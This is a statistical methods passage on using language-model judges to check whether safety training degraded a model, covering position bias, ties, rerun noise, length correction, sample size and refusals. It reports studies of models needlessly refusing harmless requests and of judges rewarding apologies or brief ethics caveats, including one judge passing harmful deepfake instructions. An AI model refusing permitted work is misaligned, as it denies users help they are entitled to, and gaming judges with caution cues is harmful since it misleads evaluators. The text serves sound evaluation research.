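Some judges favour the second answer, and others favour the first or the second depending on the prompt. These opposite preferences cancel out in the overall share of first answers chosen, but they still shrink the measured difference between the models. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, had four judges compare 419 pairs of answers in both orders. On a version that mixed Chinese and English, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer 49.4% of the time, close to an even split, but swapping the answers changed its decision on 18.4% of the pairs.

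### How strong the bias is now

Teams led by Lianmin Zheng and Peiyi Wang reported in 2023 that swapping two answers could change a judge's verdict. Newer language models change their verdicts much less often. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt again. After that subtraction, the swap changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five language models from 2026. Specialised decision models, which return a probability instead of text, did worse than those five, with up to 24 changes in 100, even though every judge had instructions to ignore the order.

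Each of those pairs contained a preferred and a rejected answer from a training dataset. Two answers from the same model before and after safety training are probably closer in quality, and the order of the answers affects a judge's verdict more when the pair is close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked for readability. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. For Gemma-3-12B the figures were 96% and 57%.

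The direction of the bias also depends on the task. When swapping the texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, it had picked the first text 97% of the time for readability but 3% of the time for student essays. A developer therefore can't reuse a value of b from another paper.

Brocai and Becker argue that contradictions on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts, because pairs that are far apart determine most of the ranking. A developer can take little reassurance from this, because a before-and-after comparison has only two models and most of its pairs may be close.

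### Judging each pair in both orders

The standard remedy, which Han and Kim used, is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the two verdicts contradict each other. Their judges gave consistent verdicts on 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs.

With this rule neither model can gain from its position, but the measured difference between them still shrinks. In the simple model above, every pair that position decides becomes a tie worth half a win, so the reported win rate is again b/2 + (1 − b)w, or 45.5%. The second verdict reduces noise, because a tie always adds half a win where a random order would add either nothing or a whole one. With b = 0.10 and a judge that is otherwise consistent, it reduces noise about as much as adding 11% more prompts would, but requires twice as many verdicts. A better reason to swap the order is to measure how often it decides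 the verdict.

If the judge only gives wins and losses, averaging the verdicts from the two orders is the same as counting contradictions as ties. The methods differ when the judge calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other. Han and Kim count that as a tie, while averaging gives the winner three quarters of a point. Averaging also makes better use of probabilities. If a judge gives the safety-trained answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, but the tie rule records no preference. For the decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

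Another option is a regression with a term for position:

log(P / (1 − P)) = δ + κs

P is the probability that the judge prefers the safety-trained answer, and s is +1 when that answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. The fitted κ measures the effect of position, and δ is the preference that remains. *DIAL* (2026) traces such models back to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that we can separate the effects of position and quality because the same two answers appear in both orders.

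A regression doesn't recover the lost difference either. With win rates of 50.5% in first place and 40.5% in second, δ is −0.18, which converts back to the average win rate of 45.5%. A regression is more useful when the orders are unbalanced, some verdicts are missing, or several judges have different biases. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a separate position term for each of three judges of summaries. The term was close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer.

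Correcting the shrinkage by hand requires assuming that, without position bias, the judge would show the same preference in the pairs decided by position as in the others. Under that assumption, the gap between 50.5% and 40.5% gives b = 0.10, and dividing 40.5% by 0.90 gives the original 45%. If the judge falls back on position only when two answers are equally good, 45.5% is already correct and the adjustment exaggerates the loss.

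### What a high tie rate can mean

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good or that the judge can't tell them apart, and either way it counts as half a win. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 80% of pairs when the answers are swapped, and these count as ties. If it prefers the safety-trained model on 45% of the rest, the reported win rate is 49%. Ties also reduce the spread of the scores, so the standard error on 805 prompts falls from about 1.8 points to 0.8, and the lower bound is 47.7%. The safety-trained model therefore passes with a 3-point margin, even if careful raters would have preferred the original on 55% of all the prompts. Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge in Brocai and Becker's readability test, was nearly this inconsistent, keeping its verdict after a swap on only 22% of pairs.

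One answer in each JudgeBench pair is objectively right, so the benchmark gives some idea of the differences missed when a judge's verdict changes with answer order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on it. Verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped were correct 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the one from the first order was correct 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Counting those pairs as ties therefore loses almost no information from the judge, but every one of those ties hides a real difference.

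The judge's instructions can also create ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 100 pairs of answers with the same correct conclusion, where one answer left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The weaker answer also had citation-style formatting, and the researchers gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore it. At the second-strictest level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 28.5% of the comparisons ties. At the strictest level, meant as a stress test, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time. The judges could still recognise clearly wrong answers, so testing them on obvious errors would not have revealed the problem.

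The output format matters too. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 difficult prompts, in both orders. When the instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other directions, ties on the same answers rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4 out of 100, which erased a lead larger than many margins.

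Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects, but it can produce even more ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. Comparing the two answers directly nearly always produced a winner and recovered some of the lost information.

The developer also has to decide how ties count. Suppose the invented comparison consists of 310 wins for the safety-trained model, 334 losses and 161 ties:

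| Tie rule | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Count each tie as half a win | 48.5% |
| Drop ties | 48.1% |
| Count each tie as a loss for the safety-trained model | 38.5% |

Dropping ties restricts the claim to prompts with a clear winner, so a 3-point margin no longer means the same thing. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calls estimates that exclude ties optimistic, because ties in human judgments cluster where two models differ little. Counting every tie as a loss is too harsh for the main test, since two identical models would fail it. Counting each tie as half a win is the sensible default, as long as the developer has people check a sample of the tied pairs. If they often see a clear winner, the judge is missing real differences.

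### Verdicts that change on a rerun

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Part of this variation comes from the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word and so repeat itself exactly, but small differences in how the provider's computers round numbers or group requests can still change a close decision.

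Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute, in which a language model marks answers as pass or fail. The code didn't set a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0, and for some borderline answers up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline answers still got different verdicts, even when Tamba forced the model to take the most likely word each time. Tamba tested few answers and chose them for being borderline, so these figures don't describe the whole evaluation. Some newer models, including three of Han and Kim's five judges, no longer accept a temperature setting, so this fix can't be used with them.

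On ordinary prompts, the share of verdicts that change on a rerun varies widely between judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. Between any two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.7% on another. Yorke found that 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, partly because each outcome combined two verdicts on a five-level scale. Most of these changes were on prompts where the judge had little or no preference, and they largely cancelled out, so the overall score moved by about a point.

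A judge can give consistent verdicts on a rerun and still miss differences in quality. The version of Yorke's judge that didn't use reasoning changed only 5.6% of outcomes on a rerun, but it called 43.5% of the pairs ties.

### Repeating verdicts or adding prompts

Whether a repeat is worth its cost depends on where the noise comes from. With N prompts and R verdicts on each, the variance of the win rate, which is the square of its standard error, is

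(V + U/R) / N

V is the variance between prompts, and U is the variance between repeated verdicts on the same prompt. Without ties, the two add up to about 0.25. If two runs disagree on a share f of prompts, U is f/2. Repeating verdicts reduces only the error from U, while adding prompts reduces the error from both.

With f = 5%, judging each of 805 pairs five times lowers the standard error from 1.76 to 1.69 points, while using the same number of verdicts on 4,025 different prompts lowers it to 0.79. Even with f = 20%, judging each pair five times lowers the standard error only to 1.45. Ayyagari's measurements are consistent with this. For the main judge, six of nine neighbouring pairs on one leaderboard were too close to separate because of the limited number of prompts, and also accounting for the judge's own variation did not change that count.

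Repeating verdicts makes more sense when new prompts are expensive, for example because specialists have to write them. It also helps when individual verdicts matter, such as when a developer picks out the worst losses for people to review. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that it took 11 verdicts for a majority to match the result of 50 verdicts with 95% probability. The study covered only 29 tasks and two older judges at temperature 1.0, so 11 is a rough guide.

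If the budget allows two verdicts per pair, the second should use the swapped order, which balances position and averages out some of the random variation. To separate the two effects, the developer can rerun a few hundred pairs in the same order and subtract the share of verdicts that change from the share that change after a swap, as Lukassen and colleagues did. If 20% change after a swap and 6% change on an identical rerun, position accounts for roughly 14 percentage points.

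### What to report

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) recommends publishing the exact output format, the tie rate, how the positions were balanced, the estimated position bias and the share of verdicts that the software could read. A before-and-after claim also needs the tie rule, the number of repeats and the share of pairs on which both orders gave the same verdict. For the invented comparison, the statement could be:

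We ran the judge on each of the 805 pairs in both orders, and it chose the same winner both times for 80% of them. We counted contradictory verdicts as half a win. The safety-trained model won 52% of comparisons when its answer came first and 45% when it came second. When we reran 200 pairs in the same order, 6% of verdicts changed.

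## Separating quality from length, caveats and refusals

Swapping the order of two answers balances the effect of position, but not the effects of length or tone. If safety training makes answers longer, more cautious or more apologetic, the judge's verdicts may reflect those changes as well as any change in quality.

### How a length bonus cancels a loss

Log-odds are convenient here because separate influences on a verdict add up. If P is the probability that the judge prefers the safety-trained answer, a simple model is

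log(P / (1 − P)) = effect of quality + effect of length

Suppose safety training lowers quality by 0.20 on this scale. That alone gives a win rate of 45%. If the answers also get longer and the extra length adds 0.20 to the judge's score, the two effects cancel and the win rate is exactly 50%. On 805 prompts, the one-sided lower bound would be 47.1%, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

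The same arithmetic can make an unharmed model look worse. If quality stays the same but the answers get shorter, a judge that scores longer answers higher will report a drop in quality.

| Effect of quality | Effect of length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0 | 45.0% |
| −0.20 | +0.20 | 50.0% |
| 0 | −0.20 | 45.0% |
| −0.20 | +0.14 | 48.5% |
| 0 | −0.06 | 48.5% |

The last two rows both give the 48.5% from the invented comparison. In one, longer answers offset most of a 5-point loss, while in the other, training did no harm and the answers are slightly shorter.

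### Which way safety training changes length

Safety training can make a model's output longer or shorter, depending on the method. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports the average output of Qwen3 reasoning models before and after several kinds of safety training, in tokens (words or pieces of words). On the GPQA science questions, training on the STAR-1 examples cut the 8B model's output from 7,554 tokens to 3,449, and the 14B model's from 5,585 to 2,736. The SafeChain examples cut them less, to 5,105 for the 8B model and 4,688 for the 14B. But one of the paper's own methods, SafB, lengthened the 32B model's output on the same questions from 5,151 tokens to 6,452, while shortening it slightly on competition mathematics. Outputs this long must be mostly reasoning, which a judge usually doesn't see, so the length of the visible answers may have changed differently.

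*SafeChain* (2025) found that reasoning models' unsafe responses to risky prompts tend to be longer than their safe ones, so training that replaces unsafe responses with safe ones would probably shorten the average response. But training can also lengthen refusals. Yuan and colleagues teach models to include a brief reason and suggest alternatives, whereas older training often produced one-sentence refusals. Since length can change in either direction, a developer has to measure the change on their own prompts.

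### How strongly judges react to style

Judges differ a lot in how much they reward length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and gave some of them an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added nothing. They then estimated the clause's effect on 15 judges on the log-odds scale. The effect was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. It was −0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, meaning that judge penalised the clause. The strongest judges were tested on only one to three sets of answers each, so their near-zero values are uncertain. Judges penalised obvious filler but rewarded text that appeared to add substance.

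*Inside the Unfair Judge*, by a different team, covers more kinds of cue. Xu and colleagues took answers to 4,500 questions, changed only their presentation and had judges mark them from 1 to 10. (Human raters confirmed that the length and tone edits left quality about the same.) These are some of the average changes in Llama-3.1-8B's marks:

| Change to the answer | Change in mark |
|---|---|
| A few extra explanatory phrases | +0.16 |
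| A statement that the answer had been carefully revised | +0.78 |
| An added academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| A note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful | −1.56 |

Across seven judges, cues meant to lower the mark had a larger effect than cues meant to raise it. The unfavourable cues lowered marks by between 0.36 points, with GPT-4.1, and 0.94, with Qwen3-14B. The favourable cues raised them by at most 0.24, even though that average includes only the five types that tended to raise marks. Xu and colleagues did not test safety caveats, but if a judge takes a caveat as a sign of weakness, it could lower the safety-trained model's mark by more than a flattering phrase of the same length would raise it.

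People like long answers too. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. With ties counted as half a win, an answer one standard deviation longer had a win rate about 10 points higher with users, 5 points higher with GPT-4o and 13 points higher with Llama. Pasch controlled for refusals and for how closely the answer matched the prompt's wording, but not for quality, and longer answers may contain more. So it would be wrong to treat all of a judge's preference for length as an error.

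### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and developers had learned that long answers scored well. Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

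log(P / (1 − P)) = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains little from extra length. The coefficient φ is how strongly the judge responds to length. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x, and the ψ values are how much each model's results depend on that difficulty.

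To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of every prompt using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fitted the other terms for each model separately. Finally, they set the length term to zero, calculated P for each prompt and averaged the results. The average still behaves like a win rate, because a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 40% into 60%.

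Correcting for length made the scores much harder to manipulate. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. In the rankings, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%, while several open models tuned on preference data fell eight places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although that improvement has a p-value of 0.07.

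Dubois and colleagues compared two simpler methods. One averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Both also reduced the effect of length, but by less. Their correlations with the Arena were 0.95 and 0.96.

Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length it asked for. The paper suggests stating a length limit in the prompt, so that both models are given the same limit. This is easy to do in a before-and-after comparison, but it no longer tests the models as people normally use them, and it would hide a real tendency to ramble.

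For two versions of one model, a developer can use a shorter regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = δ + φ × tanh(ΔL / s)

The original model is the baseline, and δ gives the win rate at equal length, so a δ of −0.20 means the safety-trained model wins 45% of the time. The difficulty term has to be left out unless there are data from other models, because one pair of answers per prompt is too little to estimate it.

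### When adjusting for length removes the effect

The regression estimates φ by checking whether the safety-trained model does better on the prompts where its answer is longer. It attributes any such pattern to the judge's response to length, although the longer answers may really be better or worse.

Suppose the safety-trained model adds a paragraph to half of its answers and leaves the length of the others unchanged. These are three invented results:

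| The added paragraph | Win rate at the same length | Win rate when longer | Overall | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that the judge likes | 45% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| A useful warning | 50% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Needless caveats | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% |

In the first row, the correction correctly reveals a loss. In the second, it removes a real improvement. The third is the worst case for a claim about safety training, because the caveats themselves make the answers worse. The judge's uncorrected scores reflected this loss, and the correction removed it.

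In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu and colleagues prove that collecting more verdicts can't, in general, separate an answer's quality from the judge's taste for length. If each answer has its own unknown quality, raising the estimated quality of every long answer and lowering the judge's assumed taste for length by the same amount predicts exactly the same verdicts. In their tests, making 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how to separate the two effects. Dubois and colleagues can get an estimate because their regression gives each model only one general strength and one dependence on difficulty, and uses length to explain the rest.

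Whether the correction helps depends on the data. On one set of answer pairs where the worse answer was written to look attractive, a correction fitted with human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On a set of news summaries where people rated longer ones higher, correcting for length made the best summaries harder to identify.

Xu and colleagues propose measuring the judge's length preference directly by showing it a short and a long version of the same content. Since the two versions are equal in quality, any preference is due to presentation. A developer could have another model lengthen a few hundred of the original model's answers without adding content, ask people to check that the quality is unchanged, and have the judge compare each pair. If the judge shows no preference, a length correction is unnecessary and could only make the results worse.

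Length-controlled win rates understate how much needless refusals hurt a model's performance. Dubois and colleagues noticed that someone could cheat their method by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, because the regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. When they tried this with GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. A one-sentence refusal is also a very short answer that usually loses, so a model that starts refusing harmless requests produces the same pattern without anyone cheating. Developers should therefore remove refusals before fitting the regression.

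The correction also makes the estimate less precise. In the table above, only about 400 of the 805 prompts have answers of equal length, and the standard error of the length-controlled win rate is 2.5 points instead of 1.8. If nearly every answer got longer, the correction would have to extrapolate to equal length from pairs of unequal length.

### How judges and users rate refusals

Pasch's main question was whether judges and users agree about refusals. An earlier paper, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), describes a classifier that was trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers, sorted the Arena's answers into types, and was right 88% of the time. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request seems harmful or inappropriate, and in a technical refusal, because it lacks some ability or information. An answer with a disclaimer expresses a concern but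 still attempts the task.

Users chose ethical refusals as the better answer in only 8% of comparisons, against 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. Those figures exaggerate the gap, because users called far more ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives these win rates:

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 52% | 50% | 50% |
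| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34% | 28.5% |

Both judges were still more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but neither was more lenient towards technical ones. A general preference for short or polite answers would not explain that difference. Pasch suggests that the judges' own training led them to favour ethical refusals, but did not test this.

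The gap between users and the automated judges is wider after controlling for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of competing answer. Pasch's estimates for wins and losses together imply that an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by about 30 points with users, 20 with Llama and 9 with GPT-4o. On these figures, if safety training made a model refuse 10% of harmless prompts that it used to answer, its win rate would fall by about 3 points with users. With GPT-4o as the judge, it would fall by less than 1 point, which few comparisons could distinguish from noise.

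That calculation is rough. A before-and-after comparison would compare a new refusal with an ordinary answer, and users chose an ethical refusal over an ordinary answer only 4% of the time, so the true loss could be larger. But many of the refusals in the data were justified, and users were more tolerant when the prompt was clearly sensitive and when the refusal was detailed and specific. Pasch takes no position on whether users or judges are right, though the judges may well be right when the request is for help with a crime. Both judges are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

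Users' behavior after a refusal is better evidence of its harm than a vote is. A model's output is partly random, so it sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared such conversations to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user writes again. Kireyev studied logs from 15 models and got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, the estimate was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. A count of continued conversations would miss those users' frustration.

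How the model declines matters too. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several strategies with full compliance and found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least. A safety-trained model could therefore become more or less pleasant to use even if it refuses as often as before.

### Judges that reward signs of caution

A judge can also rate an answer as safer just because it includes an apology. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of answers and left everything else unchanged, including any harmful content. They then had 11 judges compare the original and edited answers for safety. The correct verdict was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the answer with the apology, and GPT-4o usually did. Command R preferred the answer without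 it, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected.

In comparisons between different models' answers, adding the apology to one side moved the win rate by up to 15 points, while rewording answers to make them longer moved it by less than 2.5 points. The judges that agreed most with human annotators were not consistently the most resistant, so high agreement does not rule out this bias.

A short caveat can have the same effect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that answered a prompt in Telugu with step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertising campaign and a brief section on ethics at the end. The judge accepted the answer, citing the ethics discussion. This is a single case, but a developer can find this kind of error by reading the judge's reasons.

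These judges were rating safety. A judge of helpfulness has different instructions, but those instructions can also introduce the bias. Yuan and colleagues trained with a reward that counts both constructive alternatives and "transparent, well-reasoned refusals" as indirect help. That is sensible when the request is dangerous. But if a developer graded harmless prompts by the same standard, a courteous refusal to explain how to kill a computer process could get a good mark for helpfulness, and the safety-trained model would appear as helpful as before.

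### Checking style and refusals separately

A paper should first report the typical length of the visible answers and the refusal rate for both versions of the model on the same prompts. Medians are better than averages for length because a few very long answers can dominate an average. If readers can see that the answers grew by 40%, they know to be suspicious of a win rate near 50%.

The developer can then split the comparison by length. For the invented comparison, the result might be:

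| Safety-trained answer | Prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% longer | 450 | 52% | 47–57% |
| Within 10% | 250 | 45% | 39–51% |
| More than 10% shorter | 105 | 42% | 32–52% |

A length bonus hiding a loss would produce this pattern, but the intervals overlap, and the longer answers might have won on merit. The groups also contain different prompts, since two answers are most likely to have similar lengths when the question has a short factual answer. The table is mainly useful for deciding what to read. If people read 50 of the longer answers that won and find mostly padding, the length-controlled figure is the better estimate, but if they find useful detail, the ordinary win rate is better.

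A similar check works for separate marks. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) correlated answer length with its safety judge's marks, both overall and among refusals alone, to test whether the judge favoured wordy answers. Longer answers got slightly worse marks for harmfulness, so there was no sign that wordiness had produced the paper's safety gains. The paper notes that this is only an association, because it did not vary length on its own.

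Separate marks for correctness, usefulness and tone make it harder for a pleasant style to hide an error, even when the raters are human experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also marked the answers on several criteria. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than their own marks for accuracy and harmlessness did. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, got a failing mark for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third, got one in 5.0%. These figures show that a model can have a strong preference score and still fail often, but they don't rank the models' safety, because the models did not all answer the same questions.

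Automated labels are fairly good at identifying refusals. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges labelled translations and summaries of court material. They agreed almost perfectly on refusals (kappa 0.98) and well on disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). They agreed only coarsely on quality, and the paper dropped that measure. Answers in ordinary conversation are harder to label. The two labelling models in Kireyev's study agreed on 89% of answers. When Pasch checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels, one error was labelling a refusal that ended with a friendly follow-up question as a disclaimer. People should check a sample of the labels, especially for prompts where only one version of the model seems to refuse.

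To test the claim that quality is unchanged, the developer can sort the harmless prompts by whether the model refused them before safety training, after it, both times or neither. The report should count both new refusals and old ones that disappeared, because they can cancel out in the overall rate. The developer then sets a limit on the increase in needless refusals, perhaps 1 percentage point, and calculates the win rate only on prompts that both versions answered. The model has to pass both tests, because otherwise a developer could improve the win rate by having the model refuse the prompts it answers worst.

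## Deciding how many prompts are enough

Even a judge with no bias towards length or position gives a noisy win rate, and the main way to reduce that noise is to use more prompts. Before running the comparison, a developer can calculate how many are needed from the margin, how much scores vary between prompts, and the risks of error the developer will accept.

### The smallest detectable difference

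For an ordinary two-sided test, the smallest difference that the test detects with a given power is

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × s / √N

N is the number of prompts, and s is the standard deviation of the score on a single prompt, where a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. The value of z₁ sets how often the test reports a difference when there is none, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ sets the power, and is 0.84 for 80%. If the two models are close and the judge never calls a tie, s is 0.5.

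A test misses a true difference of exactly δ one time in five and detects a difference 70% as large about half the time. This table applies the formula to common prompt sets. The last column is the chance that a model unharmed by safety training passes a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Smallest detectable difference | Chance of passing if unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
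| MT-Bench | 80 | 15.7 points | 13% |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 6.3 points | 38% |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | 5.1 points | 50% |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 4.9 points | 52% |

The MT-Bench row applies when the developer compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them individually. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by taking two Chatbot Arena prompts from each of 250 topics. The second version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, according to SourcePulse's project listing, *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. AlpacaEval still had 805 prompts when *SP^2DPO* (2026) used it. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval's standard judge returns a probability instead of a verdict. As a result, s is usually below 0.5 and the test is somewhat more sensitive than the table indicates.

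The number of prompts, N, is easy to overstate. Li and colleagues list MT-Bench as 160 prompts, presumably because each question has two turns, and they judge each Arena-Hard pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts. Entering 160 and 1,000 in the formula would give 11.1 and 4.4 points. Both figures are too low, because two turns of one conversation are related, and so are two verdicts on the same pair of answers.

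A small study can be enough when the effect is large. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether judges of medical answers favour their own answers, was designed to detect a judge that picks its own answer 65% of the time. Detecting that with 90% power takes about 114 observations, and the study had 620 questions. A 3-point difference is a fifth of the 15-point gap between 65% and an even split, so detecting it would take about 25 times as many observations.

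### The number a non-inferiority test needs

A non-inferiority test needs

N = ((z₁ + z₂) × s / (m − d))²

Here m is the margin, and d is the true loss, which is zero if safety training did no harm. The test is one-sided, so z₁ is 1.645. With a 3-point margin, no true loss and 80% power, N is (2.486 × 0.5 / 0.03)², or about 1,720 prompts. Raising the power to 90% increases N to about 2,380. An equivalence test with 80% power also requires about 2,380 prompts, because it has to rule out a gain as well as a loss.

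The developer in the invented comparison used 805 prompts, which was too few because an unharmed model had only about an even chance of passing. The comparison had this flaw before it produced the disappointing 48.5%.

These figures apply to a margin on the judge's own win rate. If the margin is 3 points of true preference and the judge discrimination J is 0.6, the judge's win rate moves by only 1.8 points, and N rises to 1,720 / 0.6², or about 4,770. A small true loss raises it further, because the test then has to distinguish that loss from the margin:

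| True loss | Prompts needed if J = 1 | Prompts needed if J = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,720 | 4,770 |
| 0.5 points | 2,470 | 6,870 |
| 1 point | 3,860 | 10,730 |
| 2 points | 15,460 | 42,930 |

Choosing the number of prompts by assuming that training causes no loss is risky. If training causes a 1-point loss, which the developer accepted by choosing a 3-point margin, the model passes a test with 1,720 prompts only about half the time. Assuming a loss of half a point or one point is safer.

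J is also likely to be lower for a before-and-after comparison than for a typical test of the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge picked the better answer in 94.1% of pairs that were far apart in quality but only 66.3% of close ones. If errors fall equally on both sides, J is 0.88 for the far-apart pairs and 0.33 for the close ones. With no true loss, a developer would need about 2,200 prompts at the higher J and about 16,000 at the lower. Developers should therefore estimate J on pairs from the two versions they are comparing.

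Collecting thousands of verdicts is practical. Han and Kim gathered 50,000 responses from five judges for their main analysis. It is harder to find several thousand suitable prompts.

If prompts are scarce, the developer can have both models answer each one several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, in which collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The extra answers reduce the error from randomness in the answers, but not the error from having only 198 questions.

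### Pairing and ties

Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the developer marks answers separately, the spread that matters is that of the change in mark on each prompt:

s² = s_A² + s_B² − 2r × s_A × s_B

The terms s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two models' marks, and r is the correlation between the two sets of marks. The intervals that Ma and colleagues published for MT-Bench imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 marks. With a margin of 0.3 marks and no true loss, a non-inferiority test would need about 930 prompts if r were 0, which is what a formula for independent samples always assumes. It would need about 460 if r were 0.5 and 190 if r were 0.8.

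For questions with a right answer, s² is approximately the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which version is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this to test whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. They assume a typical accuracy of 50%, with 10% of answers changing between right and wrong. Under these assumptions, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

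In one test, storing some of Llama-3.1-8B's intermediate results less precisely lowered accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the drop was clearly real. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.44 points, and the same drop would not be significant in a two-sided test. A developer who made that mistake could have reported "no significant difference" despite a real loss of accuracy.

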